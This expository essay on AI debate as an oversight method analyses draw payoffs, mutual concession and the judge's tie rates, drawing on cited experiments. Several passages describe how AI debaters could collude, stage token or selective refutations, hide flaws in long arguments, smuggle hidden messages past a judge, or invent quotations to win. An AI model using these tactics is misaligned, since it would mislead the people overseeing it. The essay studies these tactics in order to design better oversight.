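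Barnes and colleagues illustrate the rules with prime numbers. The dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, and the honest one objects that there are eight. To support the nine, the dishonest debater claims that five of them are no greater than 10. The honest debater says four. In the next round, the dishonest debater claims that two primes lie between 5 and 10, and the honest debater says there is only one. The judge can see that 7 is the only one, so she can settle the debate without counting the primes up to 20.

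Under these rules, once the debate moved on to an objection, the earlier dispute no longer counted. In July 2020, Christiano described a revision in which the debaters later return to the original question and can argue it again. He thought it important that a debater who made an untenable claim eventually be penalized for it, in addition to whatever they won or lost in the narrower debate.

A similar transfer would be useful in debates that allow draws. Suppose Bob exposes Alice's inflated survival figure, but the judge still considers the choice of patient open and declares a draw. If both debaters get 1/2, Bob has gained nothing by checking. If Alice has to give him 0.1 for the false claim, she ends up with 0.4 and he ends up with 0.6, so the total is still 1.

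### What agreement tells the judge

When the debaters concede every objection before the round limit, the judge has to assume that those objections would probably have held up and that the other claims have no obvious flaws. Barnes and colleagues also tell her to assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest, so if both accept a claim, she can treat it as true.

This is sensible when both debaters are looking for flaws. Suppose a claim has a 30% chance of containing a serious flaw, and a debater who wants to win would find and report such a flaw 90% of the time. If nobody objects, the chance that the claim is flawed falls to

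(0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7) ≈ 0.04.

But if the debaters have learned to concede everything, their silence is no evidence, and the chance that a claim is wrong is still 30%. A judge who follows her instructions will think it is 4%, so mutual concession would make her more confident in claims that nobody had tested. If Alice and Bob had each exaggerated a figure, she would treat both figures as established.

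Barnes and colleagues argue that if honesty beats every dishonest strategy, honest debating is still the best way to play, however the judge rules when both debaters lie. They add that they hadn't fully worked out what the assumption might mean for training. Their argument is weaker if the judge can declare a draw, because an honest debater then needs a good chance of refuting an opponent who concedes, and that chance may be small on open moral questions.

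A concession doesn't show that an objection is good either. Barnes and colleagues are "pretty sure" that their instruction doesn't correctly describe how the judge should update. Suppose Bob has only a 10% chance of winning and raises an objection with a 20% chance of holding up. If Alice challenges it, the whole debate depends on it, so her chance of winning falls from 90% to 80%. If conceding would lower her chance only to 85%, she should concede. The judge will then assume that the objection was probably valid, although it had only a 20% chance of holding up.

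*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, December 2020) revises the rules to add a small score penalty for continuing the debate. After each round, the debaters state whether they will give up part of their score to choose which point to examine next. If neither will, the debate ends. The penalty stops a dishonest debater from returning to the same question forever, but it also discourages attacks. If a draw scored 1/2 and an attack had a 10% chance of winning and no risk of backfiring, any penalty above 0.05 would make it better to let the debate end. A designer who wants an attempted refutation before a draw should therefore remove the penalty for the first attack.

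Barnes and Christiano also let the debaters dispute, in every round, which answer is better given everything said so far. They added this because a dishonest debater could make a series of true claims with a misleading implication. Mutual concession often has the same form. Years of life and waiting time both matter, but it doesn't follow that the choice is open. Alice can accept both claims and still attack the conclusion.

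### The kidney debate with and without the requirement

Without a refutation requirement, the debate can be very short. Alice cites the 35 and 12 years of life at stake, Bob cites the one and five years of waiting, each grants that the other has a point, and the judge declares a draw. Nobody has checked the four figures, and the judge surely knew about both considerations already.

Now suppose each debater must attack the other's argument before the judge can declare a draw. Alice asks when the patients became ill. The records show that the older patient started dialysis five years ago and the younger one four years ago, but the younger patient's doctor was slow to put him on the list. Bob can still argue that a hospital should keep to its list because patients rely on it, but not that his patient has been ill for much longer. He then asks how Alice got the figure of 35 years. She admits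 that it assumes a second transplant in about 15 years, so today's kidney accounts for only 15 of the 35 years.

The judge may still declare a draw, but she has learned that the difference in time spent ill is one year instead of four. She has also learned that today's kidney alone would give the younger patient three more years than the older one, instead of 23, and that the other 20 years depend on another donor. The debaters still disagree about whether the hospital should respect the list when it doesn't reflect how long people have been ill. The hospital can act on this in future cases, for example by counting waiting time from the start of dialysis.

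The requirement also needs a consequence for debaters who ignore it. If the judge responds by flipping a coin, two conceding debaters still expect 1/2 each and have no new reason to attack. If she gives both 0, their total payoff is no longer constant, and both gain if they can convince her that a sham attack was serious.

A better rule is to give the whole reward to the only debater who made a real attempt, if the debate would otherwise be a draw. If both tried or neither did, they split the reward. Attacking a conceding opponent then pays

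1 − r − c,

where r is the chance that the attack backfires and c is its cost. With r = 0 and c = 0.06, Alice gets 0.94 by attacking and 0.50 by conceding, even if her attack has no chance of changing the judge's mind. If Bob attacks, she gets an average of 0.44 by attacking too and 0 by conceding. Attacking is therefore better whatever the other debater does.

Requiring an attempted refutation also makes training easier. A serious attack then earns more reward than a concession even if it persuades no one, so even a method like GRPO reinforces serious attacks as soon as the model tries one.

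The attack cost still gives the debaters a joint reason to collude, since each gets 0.50 if neither attacks and 0.44 if both do. But breaking the bargain now pays 0.94 in the first debate. With m again as the chance that the pair meet for another debate, keeping it is worthwhile only if

0.50 ≥ (1 − m) × 0.94 + m × 0.44,

which gives m ≥ 0.88, or an average run of just over eight debates. The designer can remove the joint gain completely by refunding the cost of the required attack.

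### Token refutations

All of this assumes that the judge can recognise a real attempt at refutation. Alice and Bob might write one sentence each, with Alice saying that waiting time is partly luck and Bob replying that youth is too, and then agree to differ. If the judge accepts this, each gets 0.50. A serious attack with a 10% chance of success averages 0.49 after subtracting 0.06 for the burden of making it, so the debaters will prefer the token exchange.

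The judge doesn't have to be very good at spotting token attempts to change this. Suppose she rejects a share t of them and mistakenly rejects a share f of serious ones. If Bob makes a token attempt and Alice makes a serious one, Alice's average payoff is

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × [1/2 + (t − f)/2] − 0.06 = 0.49 + 0.45(t − f).

She would average 0.50 by making a token attempt herself. A serious attack is therefore better if t exceeds f by a little over two percentage points. For example, a judge who rejects 10% of token attempts and 5% of serious ones meets this condition.

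Training will reward whichever token attempts the judge accepts, so her advantage in telling token attempts from serious ones is likely to shrink. It could even become negative if the debaters make their token attempts fluent and confident while serious ones are tentative and hard to follow.

Alice could also stage a convincing refutation by raising a substantial objection that she knows Bob can answer and leaving out the one he can't. She wouldn't have to say anything false, and the judge would see a strong objection followed by a good reply, as in an honest deadlock.

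*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies a related freedom in a mathematical model. One debater makes a series of estimates, and the other can dispute any of them. If the second debater never objects, the judge decides the debate on the first debater's account. The judge rejects a disputed estimate only if it is wrong by more than a fixed margin. The first debater can therefore distort many estimates slightly, still win, and use the pattern of errors to reveal information unrelated to the question. Each round may reveal very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

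Their model concerns hidden messages and doesn't include draws. Still, a debater who chooses among true objections has a similar freedom, and the judge can't detect its misuse by checking each statement separately. Holland and colleagues propose looking for discrepancies that persist over several rounds. By analogy, a designer could compare many debates to see whether Alice keeps leaving out objections that she readily makes elsewhere. Nobody has shown that this would work for staged refutations.

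### When the attack or the defence is bad

Alice must raise an objection to qualify for a draw, even if Bob's figures are correct and his argument is fair. Under the payoff rule above, attacking a conceding opponent is worthwhile unless the chance of backfiring exceeds 44%, so she has a strong incentive to make even a poor argument.

In their post on *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the DeepMind researchers accept poor arguments from the critic. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who makes the strongest case he can whether or not his client is guilty, and say the method is working correctly even if the critic lies. They can accept this because they keep only the other debater's first answer. A hospital that wants to know why a moral question is open also needs the objections to be honest. The researchers also worry that the length limit they set to protect the judge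 may have kept out some substantive criticism. A compulsory refutation involves the same trade-off, since a tight limit encourages token objections and a loose one leaves room for manipulation.

One partial solution, which doesn't come from any of these papers, is to let a debater meet the requirement by stating the best objection and explaining why it fails. Alice could say that she suspected a late referral, checked the records and found that both doctors had acted promptly. The judge would learn something useful, and Alice wouldn't have to defend an objection she thought was wrong. However, this would make staging easier, because Alice would both choose the objection and answer it.

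A serious attack can also fail against a bad argument. In debates between people about physics, Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. The honest debater knew that the conclusion was wrong but couldn't say which step was wrong.

Barnes and Christiano use formal logic to show how a dishonest debater can hide a flaw in a long argument. The debater supports a false claim with two smaller claims, exactly one of which is false, and chooses them so that either is equally likely to be the false one. Each of these gets two supporting claims, and still exactly one of the four is false. After ten levels there are 1,024 claims, and an opponent who checks one at random has about a 0.1% chance of finding the flaw. The honest debater may also need a long argument, and the dishonest one can say that the honest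 argument must have a flaw somewhere. Barnes and Christiano have no fix for this problem.

If a failed refutation were enough for a draw, a dishonest debater could get one by making a flawed argument that the opponent can't refute. In 2019, Barnes and colleagues worried that a dishonest debater might force a draw with an argument too long or confusing for either side to understand. Moral arguments probably allow this too. Bob might derive the conclusion that years of life never matter from ten principles that each sound plausible. Alice could be right to reject the conclusion without knowing which principle is false. Her failure to find the mistake would be some evidence for Bob's case, but much weaker than the judge might think.

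### Checking whether the attempts were serious

The judge could record her opinion throughout the debate. Irving and colleagues suggest asking for it after different statements, because a debate isn't working if every new statement is still changing the judge's mind at the end. The same record could help her assess whether the debaters tried to refute each other before a draw. If nothing either debater said changed her opinion, the attacks were probably weak. If an objection changed it and the reply changed it back, she has better evidence of a real contest, though the debaters could have staged the exchange.

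Another option, described by Irving and colleagues in 2018, is to have a new pair of agents speak at each step and the judge pick a winner from each pair. An agent late in the debate then has no reason to defend an earlier agent's mistake, and a new Alice wouldn't be bound by an earlier Alice's concession. But the judge would have to assess individual statements, which may be much harder than assessing the whole debate. Irving and colleagues point out that an amateur can easily see who won a game of Go but not which moves were mistakes.

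Barnes and colleagues also let a debater cross-examine a copy of the opponent that was saved earlier in the debate and has no record of what has happened since. They introduced this to catch debaters who change what they mean by an ambiguous phrase, but a judge could adapt it to look for missing objections. The system would save a copy of Alice before either debater concedes anything, and the judge would later ask the copy for the strongest objection to the older patient's case. If the copy mentions the late referral and Alice never did, the judge has a reason to reject Alice's attempted refutation. A model that had learned to hide its best objections might do so here too.

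A third critic could look for objections that both debaters left out. None of the papers discussed here proposes this, so what follows is only a sketch. Before the judge confirms a draw, the critic reads the debate and raises one new objection. If the judge agrees that the debaters should have dealt with it, the critic receives 0.2, half from Alice and half from Bob.

Suppose each debater gets 1/2 in an ordinary draw, whether or not they attacked, and the critic succeeds half the time after both concede. If each debater loses 0.1 when the critic succeeds, conceding earns an average of 0.45. A serious attack that has a 10% chance of success and takes effort worth 0.06 averages 0.49 if it leaves the critic nothing to find, so attacking becomes the better choice. The critic's reward should come out of the debaters' rewards. If it came from outside, all three could gain by leaving out an obvious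 objection and taking turns as the critic.

Even if the total payoff is fixed, two of the three players can gain at the expense of the third. Alice and Bob could both insist that the critic's objection is worthless, and the judge might believe them because they agree. Irving and colleagues note that the theory of games with more than two players is more complicated and that the most impressive results from self-play come from zero-sum games. A critic that is a copy of the same model may also miss whatever the debaters missed. The judge also has to decide whether a new objection matters, because there is nearly always something more to say about a moral question.

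The designer could also test the debaters by planting errors, such as giving Bob a record that wrongly shows a nine-year wait and giving Alice the correct date, then seeing whether she exposes the mistake before agreeing to a draw. This would show how carefully the debaters check facts. It would be much harder to plant a mistake about how much waiting time should count, because the designer doesn't know the right answer.

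## Experiments on judges that may declare a tie

Draw values, draw odds and refutation requirements all depend on when the judge calls a draw. The calculations so far assume that the judge declares a draw when both debaters concede, and that an attack on a conceding opponent wins with some probability q. Experiments with AI and human judges give a rough idea of how realistic those assumptions are.

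### Five AI judges on questions that divide people

In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) collected about 900 questions on which people disagree, from whether parallel universes exist to whether it is rude to bite your nails in public. Two of their ten datasets cover moral questions. One has 43 short stories, such as one where a virus threatens to paralyse four patients. The bone marrow of one could save them, but the procedure would paralyse that patient. For each story, 25 people had answered yes or no, and the researchers kept only stories where at most 70% gave the same answer. The other dataset has 100 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly.

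The researchers tested five models in three roles:

- As answer generator, the model answered the question itself and could say that it was debatable.
- As judge, it read two answers of up to 100 words, written by another copy of the same model to defend opposite sides. It either compared them directly, with a verdict of A, B or tie, or scored each one separately. Equal scores counted as a tie.
- As debater, two copies argued for opposite sides over three rounds, and a third copy chose a winner or called a tie.

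The table shows how often each model stayed neutral. The first figure in each cell is for the moral stories and the second for the Reddit posts.

| Model | Own answer | Comparing two answers | Scoring them separately | Judging a debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 40%, 79% | 3%, 26% | 60%, 86% | 1%, 4% |
| GPT-4o | 84%, 73% | 39%, 11% | 34%, 38% | 30%, 21% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 47%, 22% | 1%, 1% | 29%, 32% | 5%, 4% |
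| Llama 3.1 8B | 74%, 45% | 3%, 1% | 32%, 32% | 53%, 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 79%, 99% | 14%, 27% | 21%, 40% | 19%, 26% |

Most of the models called a question debatable when they answered it themselves but picked a winner when they judged other answers to it. Claude 3.5 Haiku judged each debate about the moral stories twice, once in each order, and declared a tie in one of its 86 verdicts.

Radharapu and colleagues conclude that debate fails to preserve neutrality. This holds when debate is compared with the models' own answers, but debate produced more ties than judging two written answers did in 45 of the 50 combinations of model and dataset. Four of the five exceptions were on the moral datasets. The debates may not have caused the extra ties, because the prompts also differed. In the debate prompt, recognising a tie was part of the judge's main objective, while the other prompt mentioned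 a tie only as the last of three possible outputs.

A low tie rate isn't necessarily a mistake either. The 25 people who judged each moral story had no neutral option, so a split of 13 to 12 means that people disagreed, not that each of them was undecided. A judge that picks a side does what each of those people did. This is a problem for debate because the judge picks for everyone, and users of the trained system would see only the side it picked.

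### What a decisive judge does to mutual concession

If AI judges rarely declare ties, mutual concession may be less safe than it looked. Alice and Bob could each grant that the other has a point about the kidney, and one of them could still lose.

Attacking can be more worthwhile when the judge always picks a winner. Suppose two debaters who both concede each win half the time. If an attack turns a loss into a win in 10% of debates, it raises Alice's expected reward by 0.10. Attacking also reduces her reward by 0.06, so she gains 0.04 overall. If the judge instead declares a tie when both concede, and a draw is worth 1/2, the same attack loses her 0.01.

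However, this depends on the debaters' arguments influencing the judge. Radharapu and colleagues also paired each judge with different models as debaters and found that its tie rate, averaged over all the datasets, hardly changed. They infer that a judge tends to keep its initial stance whoever is debating. A stable tie rate doesn't establish this, because a judge could call ties in 30% of debates with either pair of debaters and still reach different verdicts on individual questions. To show that a judge kept its stance, one would have to compare its verdict on each question before and after the debate.

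If they are right, though, neither debater has much reason to attack. The judges often reasoned about moral dilemmas in utilitarian terms, for example by prioritising saving more lives. Such a judge would probably favour the 25-year-old because of the 35 years of life at stake. Alice would then win without attacking, and Bob would lose whether he attacked or not. An attack by either would leave the verdict unchanged and still incur a penalty of 0.06.

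The judges' scores suggest that small differences decided many of these contests. When the judges scored the two sides separately, the scores differed by an average of about 1.1 points on a ten-point scale. Both sides were well argued, so the lower-scoring debater wouldn't have to improve much to overtake the other, unless the gap came from the judge's own moral view.

### Offering a neutral option

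All the judges in the table had an explicit option to call a tie. The researchers included this option because GPT-4o had often picked a side when it was missing in an early test of the model's own answers.

GPT-4o gave a neutral answer to 84% of the moral stories when it was offered a neutral option, and to 30% when the researchers simply asked the question. On the Reddit posts, the figure fell from 73% to 21%. The fall was much smaller on political controversies, from 94% to 78%, and on matters of taste, from 97% to 89%. So GPT-4o can give neutral answers without being offered the option, but it was far less likely to do so on moral questions.

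Several of the prompts also told the model to feel free to acknowledge merit in both views, which may have encouraged neutral answers as well as permitting them. The comparison covers only GPT-4o's own answers, so it doesn't show how often the model would declare a tie as a judge if nobody had mentioned ties.

### Could debaters get a tie by saying little?

In another test, the researchers had GPT-4o judge one-word answers such as "yes" and "no". It called a tie on 96% of the moral stories and 99% of the Reddit posts, compared with 39% and 11% when it compared full answers. When it scored the one-word answers to the Reddit posts separately, it gave 592 of 600 the lowest score. The researchers used different judging prompts in these tests, so brevity may not explain the whole difference.

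Alice and Bob might therefore draw if each gives only a bare answer, with Alice saying "the younger patient" and Bob saying "the older patient". But the judge called these ties because both answers were poor. Nobody tested a one-word answer against a full one, though the full answer would very likely win. If Bob says almost nothing, Alice's chance of winning by adding even one decent argument could be close to 1, so silence is a bad strategy for Bob unless Alice is silent too.

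A well-written concession is a safer way to seek a tie. The researchers noticed that judges who scored answers separately often gave both the same score when both positions were well expressed. Two well-written paragraphs that each concede the other side's point would fit that description. The tests included no such paragraphs, because the researchers had told the models to defend their assigned sides without conceding.

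Brevity also affected judges less where one answer was easier to defend. On a dataset that asks which of two events better explains a short story, GPT-4o called only 7% of one-word comparisons a tie, apparently because it could tell which event was more plausible without an argument. Saying little therefore wouldn't protect a debater on a question where the judge already has a view.

### Strict instructions and lost distinctions

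Those tests used models from 2023 and 2024. More recent experiments show that a judge's tie rate depends heavily on its instructions, though these experiments used factual questions.

Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, studied judges that favour answers with citations even when the citations add nothing. The usual remedy is to tell the judge to ignore presentation. They tested five prompts on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash. All five allowed a tie, and they ranged from a plain request for a preference to a strict prompt that required a tie in some circumstances.

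The most useful test for debate has 100 pairs of answers in which both reach the same correct conclusion but one leaves out or weakens a step in the reasoning. Two people independently preferred the more complete answer in 91 of the pairs. With the plain prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the more complete answer every time. When told to put correctness first, it did so 71.5% of the time and called a tie in the rest. With the strictest prompt, it chose the more complete answer 11% of the time, and GPT-5.5 did so 2% of the time. The strictest prompt was meant as a stress test, so the drop to 71.5% with the correctness-first prompt is more worrying.

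When one answer was plainly wrong, the judges still picked the right one at least 93% of the time. A designer who tested a debate judge only on clear errors would therefore miss the problem. The judge would detect that Alice had inflated 35 years to 50, but might call a tie after she weakened Bob's argument without refuting it.

If those rates carried over to debate, strictness could determine whether Alice attacks. Suppose her chance of success equals the judge's rate of choosing the better answer, a draw is worth 1/2, attacking has no risk of backfiring, and the attack cost is 0.06. Attacking with an argument of the same quality would then gain her about 0.30 at a rate of 71.5% but lose her 0.005 at 11%.

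Some of the extra ties were reasonable. In a separate set of pairs, one answer was only slightly more specific than the other, and at least one human annotator called a tie on 96% of the pairs. Under the two middle prompts, the models called ties on 96% to 100% of them. Since ties were reasonable on this set but mistakes on the other, a designer can't evaluate a debate judge by its overall tie rate.

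Zhao and colleagues recovered most of the lost distinctions by splitting the judging into two steps. The model first rewrites each answer as a plain record of its conclusion, reasoning and any missing support, then compares the two records without seeing the original presentation. With this method, the three commercial models chose the more complete answer 97% to 100% of the time, at five to six times the price. The first step does part of the judging, since it records what is missing.

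A debate judge could similarly start by listing the objections each debater raised and which of them the other answered. An empty list would reveal mutual concession before the judge reached a verdict. The list would help less against a staged refutation, because staged objections and answers would fill it.

### Ties that come from the judge's limitations

A tie can also mean that the judge missed a difference. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) studied how well AI models judge search results. The models called a tie in about 24% to over 45% of comparisons between a more relevant passage and a less relevant one, and ties became more common as the passages got closer in quality. When the models did pick a winner, they were right more than 85% of the time, so they missed differences more often than they preferred the worse passage.

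GPT-5 showed the opposite tendency in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026). It gave identical scores to 67% of pairs when it scored responses separately, but almost always picked a winner when it compared 7,000 pairs directly and could answer A, B or tie. Claude 3.5 Haiku's ties on the moral stories similarly fell from 60% to 3%. Designers can therefore reduce ties by asking for a direct comparison, but on an open moral question the extra verdicts may only reflect the judge's preferences.

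Some ties arise because the judge contradicts itself. AI judges often favour whichever answer they read first, so researchers commonly ask for a verdict in both orders and record a tie if the two differ. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead adds up the probabilities the model gives each verdict in the two orders. Suppose the judge gives Alice 60%, Bob 30% and a tie 10% when it reads Alice first, and Alice 40%, Bob 50% and a tie 10% when it reads Bob first. The verdicts differ, so the usual method records a tie. In *TrustJudge*, the sums are 100 for Alice, 80 for Bob and 20 for a tie, so Alice wins.

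Their methods for resolving ambiguous ties made judges more consistent. They count it as a contradiction if a judge finds response X equal to Y and Y equal to Z, but prefers X to Z. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, these contradictions and circular preferences together fell from 15.2% to 4.4% of the groups of responses tested. Most of the original contradictions had involved ties.

This measure of consistency can be misleading for moral questions. Someone who thinks an extra month in the queue doesn't settle the kidney case will call it a tie with or without that month, but will find the older patient's claim stronger with it. One would expect these verdicts if the considerations can't be ranked, but Wang and colleagues would count them as a contradiction. Breaking the ties would make the judge look more consistent by removing the appropriate verdict for an open question.

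### Human judges who can stop while unsure

A judge can also report a probability instead of choosing between a win and a tie. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues tested this with human debaters and judges in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). Two debaters read a science fiction story, and one defended the correct answer to a question about it while the other defended an incorrect answer. The judge saw only their arguments and short quotations from the story. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and decided whether to continue the debate. The judge could stop with both answers at 50%.

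The judge's score was

log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the final probability given to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. This rewards honest uncertainty, since a judge does best on average by reporting what she really believes. It also makes her stop when another round isn't worth the penalty. An undecided judge should pay for one more round only if she expects it to move her to at least about 63% for one side or the other.

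With human debaters, judges favoured the correct answer 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard from a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. The debate judges' average score was −0.89, better than the −1 they would have scored by stopping at once with 50% on each answer. With GPT-4 as the debaters, the average was −1.20, worse than stopping at once. An option to stop while unsure helps only if judges know when to use it. In human debates, 25% of the mistaken verdicts came after a single round, before either debater could answer the other.

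The way debaters were scored creates a problem, though the study's questions largely made it hard to see. Each debater scored log₂ of the judge's final probability for that debater's answer. The scores counted towards leaderboards, and the judges' hourly pay didn't depend on their scores. If the judge ends at 50%, each debater scores −1. If she ends at 90% for one side, the winner scores −0.15 and the loser −3.32, an average of −1.74. The debaters' combined score is therefore highest when the judge is undecided, much like in a game where a draw is worth more than half a win.

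In these debates the honest side had little reason to cooperate. The honest debater received the same score as the judge, except for the judge's penalty for continuing, so honest debaters averaged slightly better than −0.89, compared with the −1 they would get from an undecided judge. On the kidney question neither debater can expect an advantage, and two evenly matched debaters would both gain from keeping the judge at 50%. A designer training AI debaters could remove this shared interest by rewarding each one with the probability itself that the judge assigns to its side, because the two rewards would then always add up to 1.

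Michael and colleagues expected that some debates might end in stalemate because the arguments were too complex for the judge. They hoped that a judge who could report uncertainty would at least avoid a confident mistake. They also caution that debate might work differently on ethical questions. Their judges began with almost no opinion, which is much harder to arrange for a question about who should live longer than for one about an unfamiliar story.

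### Whether the judge should be allowed to abstain

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes plans for a similar option, in which a debate can go undecided if neither side makes a complete and convincing case. The aim is to stop a debater from winning with an argument too tangled for anyone to refute.

Letting the judge abstain makes it harder for a dishonest debater to win. The dishonest debater has to make a case that the judge finds sufficient, and the honest debater has to fail both to rebut it and to make a sufficient case of their own. Winning also becomes harder for the honest debater, because being slightly more convincing is no longer enough. This tradeoff is reasonable if honest debaters have a built-in advantage, which is an assumption behind the whole method.

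How much abstention helps depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose the judge is unsure in 20% of debates and would otherwise guess, picking each side half the time. Abstaining prevents wrong verdicts in 10% of all debates and gives up right verdicts in another 10%. If a single wrong verdict could be disastrous, abstaining is well worth it. If only average performance matters, as in much of training, it may gain nothing. On the kidney question there may be no wrong verdict to prevent, so the reason to abstain there is to give the hospital an honest report.

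The experiments in the update didn't let the judge declare a tie. The judge, a version of Claude 2, had to choose between two answers about a hidden story. Each debater's reward was the difference between the judge's logits (the raw scores a model turns into probabilities) for the two answers, with the sign reversed for the opponent. The two rewards therefore always added up to 0, and both were 0 when the judge was undecided. The researchers at first added a separate reward for generally good writing, which meant the totals no longer had to be 0, but they later found that they didn't need it.

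This is close to a graded score with a balanced draw, and it worked reasonably well on questions with known answers. The judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7% as the debaters and the judge trained together. But the debaters never saw each other's arguments, so neither could attack the other's concession or concede in return.

### Measuring the success of an attack

None of these judges faced debaters trained to exploit a tie. Such training could change the tie rates a great deal, because debaters would learn which phrases lead a particular judge to treat the question as open. In the DeepMind experiment on mathematics, a critic learned to win votes from a weakened judge by inventing quotations, and a debater rewarded for ties could find equally specific tricks.

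The experiments also do not measure q, since none compares debates where both sides concede with debates where only one does. That comparison would take fairly little work. A researcher could write several hundred moral debates that end in mutual concession and record the judge's verdicts, then replace Alice's last statement with a serious attack and record the verdicts again. The share of ties that became wins for Alice would estimate q, and the share that became losses would estimate r. Repeating the test with weak or unfair attacks would show whether the judge rewards only good objections or any objection.

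## Experiments on whether AI debaters concede or keep disagreeing

A judge who rewards every good objection still won't hear one if both debaters concede. Suppose Bob grants that the 25-year-old has a strong claim to the kidney and stops arguing. Alice's argument might have persuaded him, or he might have learned that a draw gets him at least as much reward as continuing to disagree. He might also be deferring. Developers train chat models partly on people's ratings, and people tend to like agreement, so a model can enter the debate already inclined to go along with whatever it has just read.

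A concession looks the same to the judge whether Bob makes it for the reward, out of a habit he had before training, or because Alice's argument was better, but the remedies differ. Lowering the draw value d from 1/2 to 1/3 gives Bob less reason to concede for the reward. It may do little about the habit, at least early in training. If Alice's argument was better, the change gives Bob an incentive to dispute a point he accepts.

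An experimenter could tell these causes apart. If Alice gave her verdict without reasons, Bob would still concede if he was deferring to her, but not if he needed her reasons to persuade him. If the reward is causing the concessions, they should become more common as d rises, and Bob should still be able to state a good objection when asked outside the debate.

### Agreement with no reward at stake

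*Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) measured how readily models concede when they aren't rewarded for winning or drawing. It used 1,000 posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, selecting those on which commenters disagreed most. Pairs of models discussed who was at fault until they agreed or had completed four rounds. Each model could blame the poster, clear the poster, blame everyone, blame nobody or ask for more information.

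There was no judge. The researchers only prompted the models, instructing them to put finding the correct verdict first and not to change their verdicts just to agree.

In one version, both models answered at the same time in each round and then read each other's reasons. The table gives shares of all 1,000 dilemmas.

| Pair | Agreed at once | Never agreed | Changed its first verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
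| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 | 66.1% | 9.4% | Claude 28.2%, GPT 3.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 53.0% | 11.5% | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 53.6% | 17.4% | GPT 0.6%, Gemini 41.2% |

A model could change its verdict only if the pair disagreed at first. Claude and GPT disagreed on about 34% of the dilemmas, and in those cases Claude changed its verdict about five times in six, while GPT changed its verdict about one time in eleven. Across the three pairs, 62% to 76% of the initial disagreements ended in agreement, even though the researchers had picked these dilemmas because people were divided on them.

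Some changes of verdict weren't concessions. Gemini changed its verdict on 41.2% of the dilemmas it discussed with GPT, but only 29.0% ended in a late agreement, so it must sometimes have moved to a verdict GPT didn't share or returned to its earlier one.

Some of the changes may also be noise, because the models' answers vary randomly. Claude's opening verdict matched the one it gave alone only 71% to 78% of the time, and Gemini's matched about 54% of the time. Working alone, Gemini blamed everyone in about a quarter of the dilemmas, but it did so in only 6% or 7% when the prompt described a debate, before it had read anything from an opponent. A fair measure of deference would subtract the changes a model makes when simply asked to think again.

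### Reading an answer before giving one

In another version, the models answered in turn, so the second model read the first one's verdict and reasons before giving its own. When Claude answered before GPT, they agreed in the first round nearly 90% of the time, compared with 66% when neither could see the other's answer. When GPT answered first, that rate was only 40%. Claude was apparently less likely to agree with GPT when it had read GPT's answer than when it hadn't.

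GPT deferred to Claude very often if it hadn't yet answered and almost never if it had. Claude's reasons were presumably about as good in both versions of the experiment, so their quality can't explain the difference. GPT either defers too much before it has answered or too little afterwards, and the experiment can't show which.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a statistical model to separate the two tendencies. For each possible verdict v,

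log-odds of v = θ + φ + α·(1 if v was the model's own last verdict) + γ₁·(mentions of v in earlier rounds) + γ₂·(mentions of v earlier in the same round).

Here θ is the model's general tendency to give that verdict and φ is how well the verdict suits the dilemma. The paper calls α inertia and the two γs conformity. The table shows how much each one multiplies the odds.

| | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
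|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating its own last verdict | 8.31 | 4.39 | 2.76 |
| Each mention earlier in the same round | 9.20 | 1.03 | 5.21 |
| Each mention in earlier rounds | 1.30 | 1.47 | 0.99 |

If GPT would otherwise choose a verdict 20% of the time, its chance of choosing it rises to about 70% when another model has just given that verdict. Claude's chance, from the same starting point, stays at about 20%. In further debates with DeepSeek-V3.2, reading a verdict roughly halved DeepSeek's odds of giving it. Not all language models defer, so a designer can't assume that a particular debater will.

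These numbers cover only the verdicts, not the reasons given for them, so they aren't enough to distinguish deference from persuasion. The researchers also looked at the values each model appealed to, such as personal autonomy or empathy. When models started out disagreeing and ended up agreeing, the overlap between their values grew by 30% to 60%, compared with 6% to 17% in debates that never reached agreement. This looks like persuasion, but a model that switches for any reason still has to justify its new verdict, and it can do so by repeating its opponent's justification.

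Claude and GPT failed to agree on 9.4% of the dilemmas under the original prompt, 6.2% when the prompt gave agreement the same weight as correctness, and 18.4% when it put convincing the opponent first. For GPT and Gemini, the figures were 17.4%, 7.3% and 23.9%. Claude and Gemini failed slightly more often under both alternative prompts. Agreement therefore rose for two of the three pairs when the prompt encouraged it, although Sachdeva and van Nuenen write that it didn't.

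In the kidney debate, if Bob resembles GPT-4.1 and reads Alice's case before stating his own, he may concede before any payoff can influence him. Having both debaters commit to a position at the same time would remove much of that deference, but it could make them stubborn.

### Defending a side the model doesn't hold

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) also relied on prompts alone, but its prompt forbade debaters to concede or abandon their side, so the study can't measure concession. It does show which side a model picks when the goal is to win, and how it argues for a position it doesn't hold.

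The researchers began with 300 subjective questions, most of them moral dilemmas, such as whether a scientist should continue a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. To establish the initial positions of o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, they asked each model every question five times and then asked it again in different words. They dropped every question on which rewording changed any model's answer, which left 145.

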